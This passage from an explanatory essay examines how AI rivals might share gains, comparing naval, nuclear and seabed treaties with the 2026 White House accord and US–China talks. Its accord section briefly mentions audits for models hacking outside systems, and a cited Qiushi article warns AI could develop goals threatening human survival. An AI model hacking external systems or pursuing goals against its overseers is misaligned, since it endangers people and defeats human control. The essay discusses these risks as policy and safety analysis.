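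In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the 2013 model, a leader whose runner-up is sure to step aside can be as careful as if it had no rival.

The pledge left OpenAI to decide whose values were acceptable, so it was weakest when rivals disagreed most, and it could hardly have reassured a Chinese laboratory. It was also written for a race with one clear leader. When several companies are close together, more than one may seem likely to succeed within two years, and the pledge doesn't specify which of them OpenAI should help.

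It is unclear whether the pledge still stands. Not For Private Gain lists it as having survived the restructuring along with the rest of the charter. But Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published on 26 April, omits it and says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts". Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported this as the end of the promise to step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the pledge in it. Rivals can't safely rely on a promise that is in the charter but missing from the company's newer statement of principles.

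OpenAI now presents wide access to AI as its answer to the race. Euronews quotes Altman comparing AGI to the "ring of power" and proposing to share it broadly so that nobody has the ring. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman write that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", while calling for shared safety standards. This argument is hard to reconcile with the old pledge, which would have concentrated effort in a single project for the sake of safety. Broad access to products also doesn't settle who controls the most capable system, and a company that sells access can withdraw it.

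## What have rivals agreed on in practice, and did they settle the shares?

Rival powers have divided dangerous or valuable things before, with mixed results. In 1922 five countries agreed how many battleships each could own. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised civilian technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea set out who would profit from mining the ocean floor. All three treaties dealt openly with how to divide shares, which the AI agreements of 2026 barely address.

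### Five battleships to three

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. When the powers met in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American ships, finished or under construction, if the others made similar cuts. The treaty they signed three months later set these limits.

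| Country | Total battleship tonnage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Hughes wanted to divide tonnage in proportion to existing strength, which gave Japan 60% of the American total. Japan's naval experts wanted 70%. They believed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% larger than the defending one. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's under a 70% limit, below that threshold, and 67% larger under a 60% limit. The two sides also disagreed about how to measure existing strength. The Americans counted ships under construction and the Japanese wanted to count only finished ones, so each side's method favoured its own claim.

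American codebreakers reading Japan's telegrams learned that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to, so Hughes held out for that figure. In return, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to add fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder.

The treaty stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, but the competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. The 1930 London treaty allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese officers considered this a humiliation. The prime minister who had pushed the treaty through was shot by a nationalist that November and died of his wounds the next year. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. It demanded the same ceiling for every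 navy, and walked out of the next talks when the others refused.

Japan did worse without the treaty. The American economy was several times larger, and in 1940 Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944, which gave them a reason to fight soon. The 5:3 ratio had probably been a better deal for Japan than an open race, and the head of its delegation had defended it for that reason. The ratio failed partly because many Japanese saw it as a mark of inferior rank.

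Computing capacity is the closest thing in AI to battleship tonnage, since it is expensive, slow to build and fairly easy to see. But a ratio based on existing strength would be much harder for China to accept than 5:3 was for Japan, because it would be 5:0.7 on the computing figures given earlier.

Checking compliance would be harder too. The satellite estimate of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, described earlier, had an upper bound almost four times its lower bound. Inspectors couldn't enforce a ratio of five to three with estimates that imprecise, though they might if they could go inside the building. If a navy broke the treaty, its rivals had several years to respond while it built the extra ships, but the rivals of a state that secretly trained a better model might have only months.

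### Reactors in exchange for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promised never to build any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

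India refused to sign the treaty, calling it discriminatory because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. The supplier countries then tightened their export rules, and many poorer treaty members complained that rich countries were withholding the civilian technology they had promised. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, although it still had not signed, so India had both the bomb and access to civilian technology.

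Most countries have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Technical difficulty was only one reason. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American or Soviet protection instead, and some never wanted one.

The similarity to AI is the offer of useful technology in return for restraint, which the previous section examined in theory, but the technology is different. The isotope that bombs need makes up less than 5% of the uranium in most power reactor fuel and usually about 90% in weapons, so inspectors can measure how close a country is to a weapon. There is no comparable measure for distinguishing an AI model that designs medicines from one that could help its owner dominate everyone else.

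The treaty also didn't divide anything between the main rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it together, and neither had to give up any weapons. Under a similar AI treaty, the United States and China would offer other countries access to their models if those countries agreed not to build their own. That could leave fewer countries in the race, but the two leaders would still be racing each other.

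The negotiators made agreement easier by leaving details for later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed agreement on artificial superintelligence, notes that each country settled its inspection arrangements separately with the agency. It suggests that an AI treaty might likewise leave exact thresholds out of the main text. Postponing details works for technical limits, which experts can adjust as they learn more, but it is riskier for shares. A government that signs without knowing its share may find the winner of the race too strong to bargain with when talks resume.

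### A tax on mines that nobody had dug

In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the deep seabed should be the common heritage of mankind. Companies expected to collect lumps of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from it within a few years. Only a handful of rich countries could do this, but all countries had a vote on the rules.

The 1982 convention set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. Under one option, a company would pay 5% of the value of its metals for the first ten years and 12% after that. The convention also limited how much companies could mine and required them to sell their technology to the Authority's own mining business if that business couldn't buy similar equipment elsewhere.

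Under the rules the negotiators agreed on, a company that wanted to mine had to propose an area big enough for two mines and split it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part to reserve for itself or for developing countries. This gave the company a reason to divide the area fairly, because if it split the value 70–30, it could be left with the 30.

The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, but the United States voted against it. Ronald Reagan objected to the technology transfer, the production limits and an Authority in which America could be outvoted. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. These countries could mine without the treaty, and the United States already had a law to license its own companies.

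In 1994 the other countries gave way on most of this. A new agreement removed the compulsory transfer of technology, the production limits and the fixed payment rates, and offered the United States a guaranteed seat on the Authority's council. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate never approved the convention. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. A Canadian company, The Metals Company, soon applied for one through its American subsidiary. The company already had exploration rights in areas reserved for developing countries, because Nauru and Tonga had sponsored it. By then countries had been disputing how to share the revenue from deep-seabed mining for more than forty years, though nobody had yet mined there commercially.

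Of the three cases, this one is the most like a dispute over who should benefit from AI. A large majority claimed a share of something that only a few could reach, and those few could go ahead without permission. The majority won the vote but couldn't make the strongest country accept the result. The treaty offered miners a legal claim that other countries would recognise, but the American government didn't think this was a good enough reason to accept the treaty's terms.

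The method of dividing sites could work for some of what AI rivals compete over, such as a stock of chips, which one government could divide into two lots before letting the other choose, but it couldn't divide a decisive lead. Seabed mining also lacks the two features that make the AI race so dangerous. A careless miner would not have threatened its rivals' survival, and the first company to mine would not have been able to dictate terms to everyone else. The United States could stay out of the convention at little risk, whereas staying out of an agreement on AI could mean sharing in a disaster.

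### A safety accord with no speed limit

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. The accord's name is misleading, because the American government now officially uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, however capable.

The accord's text is very short. It describes four layers of checks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't hack into outside systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent auditor should check them again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to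 meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Its terms don't cover profits, ownership or access to the most capable models. The nearest thing to a promise about shares that day was Trump's spoken remark that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities" near their data centers, which Reuters quotes in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

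Supporters value the accord mainly as a way for the industry to take responsibility. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that safety "is how trust is earned". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also stressed the need for public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies had reason to worry about public confidence, since 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September feared that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

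Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, and none of these arguments is that it will. Each lab would still ignore the danger it adds for the others and improve its chance at the prize by going faster. The accord also leaves the prize the same size, since no signatory promised to share it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, Anthropic's leaked prospectus showed a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

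Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. Gan estimates that raising the share of computing every lab uses for safety from 5% to 10% would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 67.5%. The reduction is modest partly because the labs would respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 59%. If audits made safety research more productive instead, Gan finds that faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit. The accord allows its measures to be made law later, which would make the audits compulsory but still let each company go as fast as it liked.

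Gan's model can't measure how well audits work and may understate their effect. If an auditor found that an AI model was breaking into outside systems, and the board kept it off the market until engineers had fixed the problem, the accord would slow down the company that built it. But a rival with a more lenient auditor would then pull ahead, and no signatory can penalise that rival.

The auditors could also reveal a company's hidden progress to its rivals sooner, and Fudenberg and Koh found that this would make a safe pace easier to sustain. But under the accord, the auditors report to the company's own board, and no one is required to publish their reports. Sharing even a summary with the other signatories would make the accord much more useful for slowing the race.

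Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but called the accord only "a start". Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He didn't say who would sit on it or whether it could limit how fast companies build AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, a few days before the companies signed their accord. A White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", which was to meet by November. Both governments confirmed that they would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would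 qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

The word "benefits" leaves room to discuss who gains, but nothing announced at the summit addressed that question, and the dialogue committed neither side to share anything. Analysts told CBS News that the new working groups mattered because they could keep disputes from escalating. That is useful, since a false alarm about a rival's AI could start a conflict that neither side wanted, but an incident channel would not make either side less eager to win.

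Trump soon made clear that he didn't see the summit as the start of a joint effort. Within a week of the summit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026) reports that in his speech to the United Nations just before the summit, he promised to encourage AI instead of reining it in.

The two presidents met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The only guardrail his officials described was about weapons. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to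 use nuclear weapons.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). In *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, Ordoñez (2026) reported few results beyond a joint statement on unity over some issues. So there is no detailed public text that either side could accuse the other of breaking.

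Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he adds that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

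The two governments may have been able to agree because a rule that keeps humans in charge of weapons protects both from accidents, whoever is ahead, without requiring either to give up anything it hopes to win. A rule about shares would require at least one of them to accept less than it might get by racing.

The United States still offers China some access to its technology. Bessent said that Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a licence, but had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. This fits the earlier point that a country has little reason to depend on technology its rival can withdraw.

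Chinese officials show signs of taking the danger more seriously than they used to, which matters because a shared danger helps rivals agree only if both recognise it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the article may give only the journal's own view, and it didn't call for slowing down.

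### The companies' own proposals

Some company leaders want to go further than the accord. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

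On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed more specifically that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing such a limit on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better predictions.

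Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without improving its text prediction. The naval powers had the same problem when they limited battleships and then competed in cruisers.

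The kind of limit also affects who gains, even if nobody mentions shares. Suppose one laboratory's best model scores 174 on a capability scale, its rival's scores 166, and both improve by a point a month. Under a ceiling of 180, the leader stops after 6 months and the rival catches up 8 months later. If both instead halve their speed, the leader stays 8 points ahead, and the rival needs 16 months instead of 8 to reach 174. The laboratory that is behind should therefore prefer a ceiling, while the leader should prefer that both slow down. The same applies to the United States and China, so a negotiation about safety limits could easily become one about shares.

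Pacing would also affect people outside the talks. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. The worry is reasonable, since in Gan's model the labs gain a great deal from a common limit. It is a reason to ask who else should have a say in the limits, though it does not show that slowing down would be wrong.

### Why talks about shares are legally risky

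Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work needn't wait for an exemption. On 18 September, before the accord, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

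Public statements of support are much weaker than a contract, and a court may well find that there was no agreement. But a binding limit on speed would be the kind of agreement the subscribers allege. Gan notes that American officials judge joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Safety standards have a good chance of passing that test. Even so, Gan cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings promised in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

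An agreement to divide the gains would be much harder to defend. American courts have long held that competitors break the law when they split up a market or pool their profits, regardless of whether the public might benefit. A company can promise some of its future profits to charity on its own, but a contract under which every leading company gives up part of the prize, like the one Bova and colleagues proposed, might need the government's approval first. The law therefore gives companies a reason to discuss audits and avoid discussing shares, although they are hurrying because of the size of the prize.

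Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for safety standards, but probably not for profit-sharing between rivals, because officials can't promise that private customers won't sue.

### What governments say about sharing

The United States wants to lead in AI and have its friends use what it builds. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* starts from the premise that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". It also proposes exporting American chips, models and standards to countries that join an American alliance. Allies would be able to buy the technology, but the United States would keep control of it.

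Chinese officials put more emphasis on equality between states. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, which is one of the few kinds of sharing that the giver can't take back.

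Each position suits the country that holds it. The United States is ahead, so it has the most to lose from equal shares. China is behind in computing capacity and gains influence when other countries see American control as the problem. China's leaders haven't said they would share a decisive lead if they had one, so their statements are weak evidence of how they would treat a rival that lost the race.

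The American and Chinese governments have supported some of the same wording. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI skills. Both call for closing the gap between rich and poor countries, but neither requires anyone to fund this.

The United States and China disagree more about who should decide. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, finds that their policy statements conflict over the role of the United Nations and which values the rules should reflect. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI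 centrally. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum, and can usually count on support there from many developing countries.

Those countries want money, technology and a bigger say in how AI develops. They called for that bigger say during the General Assembly of September 2026, when Singapore also proposed a UN convention on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had earlier proposed a voluntary fund of up to $3 billion to help poorer countries build basic AI capacity. The full amount would be about 0.15% of the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic's prospectus envisaged for a single company.

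Their position resembles the one they held in the seabed talks. They have a majority in the General Assembly, but its resolutions don't bind the countries that have the technology. They also have less to offer than they had in the nuclear bargain, because few of them could build a leading AI system, so few can offer to refrain from building one. A settlement between the United States and China could make them much safer without giving them any of the gains.
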